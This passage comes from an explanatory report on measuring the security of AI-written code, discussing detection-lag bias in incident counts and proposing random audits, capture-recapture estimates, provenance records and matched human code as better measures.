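| AI's share of the code | Flaws per line, compared with human code |
|---|---|
| 5% | About twice as many |
| 10% | The same |
| 30% | About a quarter as many |

Incident counts also miss flaws that people have not found yet. Suppose human and AI-written code contain equally many flaws per line, and people find them at the same rate of 0.24 a year. If the output of human code grows by 5% a year, people will have found 0.24/(0.24 + 0.05), or about 83%, of its flaws. If the output of AI-written code doubles every six months, they will have found only 15% of its flaws. Comparing all known flaws per line would then make AI-written code look five to six times safer, only because it is newer.

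Researchers can correct for both losses, but the result may still favour either side. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that earlier research had shown it is futile to judge software quality by the raw number of vulnerabilities found. The same objection applies to judging AI tools this way.

### Better measures

In a random audit, researchers choose a random sample of software in use and spend a fixed amount of effort on each program, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone has already found or published a flaw. The audit by Deng and colleagues comes close to this for one kind of application. If researchers repeated such an audit every year with the same methods, a change in the result would reflect a change in the code rather than in the number of people searching.

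Auditors miss flaws too, but they can estimate how many by having two teams work independently. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 60/0.6 = 100 in total, and the two teams together missed 20. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. The estimate tends to be too low when some flaws are hard for everyone to find, because both teams will miss the same ones.

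Attribution would be easier if AI coding tools recorded which lines they wrote, which model they used and whether the developer edited the result. The editor in the New York experiment already did much of this by saving the accepted suggestions and regular copies of each file. Such records would also show how much code AI tools write, which researchers need to know to turn incident counts into rates.

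Wang and colleagues distinguish marking code as a tool writes it from trying to recognise AI-written code afterwards. Marks are easier to verify, but the companies that run the models have to cooperate. Marks also can't cover code that already exists, and a fragment is hard to trace once someone has copied it to another platform. If developers can switch the marks off, those who do may have different security habits from those who leave them on.

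The third measure is matched human code, code that people wrote without AI for similar tasks, in the same projects and at about the same time. Random assignment, as in the controlled experiments, is the best way to get it. Researchers can also look for it in existing commits, but it will become harder to find as more developers use AI.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
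| Random audit | How many flaws are in use, including unreported ones | Who wrote them |
| Provenance records | Which code AI wrote, and how much | Whether the code is flawed |
| Matched human code | Whether AI-written code has more flaws than human code | How many extra programs and flaws people ship because of AI |

A study could combine all three. Researchers would take a random sample of recent files from projects with reliable records of whether AI or a person wrote the code, match AI-written files with human-written ones, and have auditors examine them without knowing which was which.

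If 15% of human-written files and 20% of AI-written files had a flaw, the study would need about 900 files of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sandoval and colleagues needed a little over an hour for each program. At that pace, 1,800 files would take nearly 1,900 hours, or about a year's work for one person.
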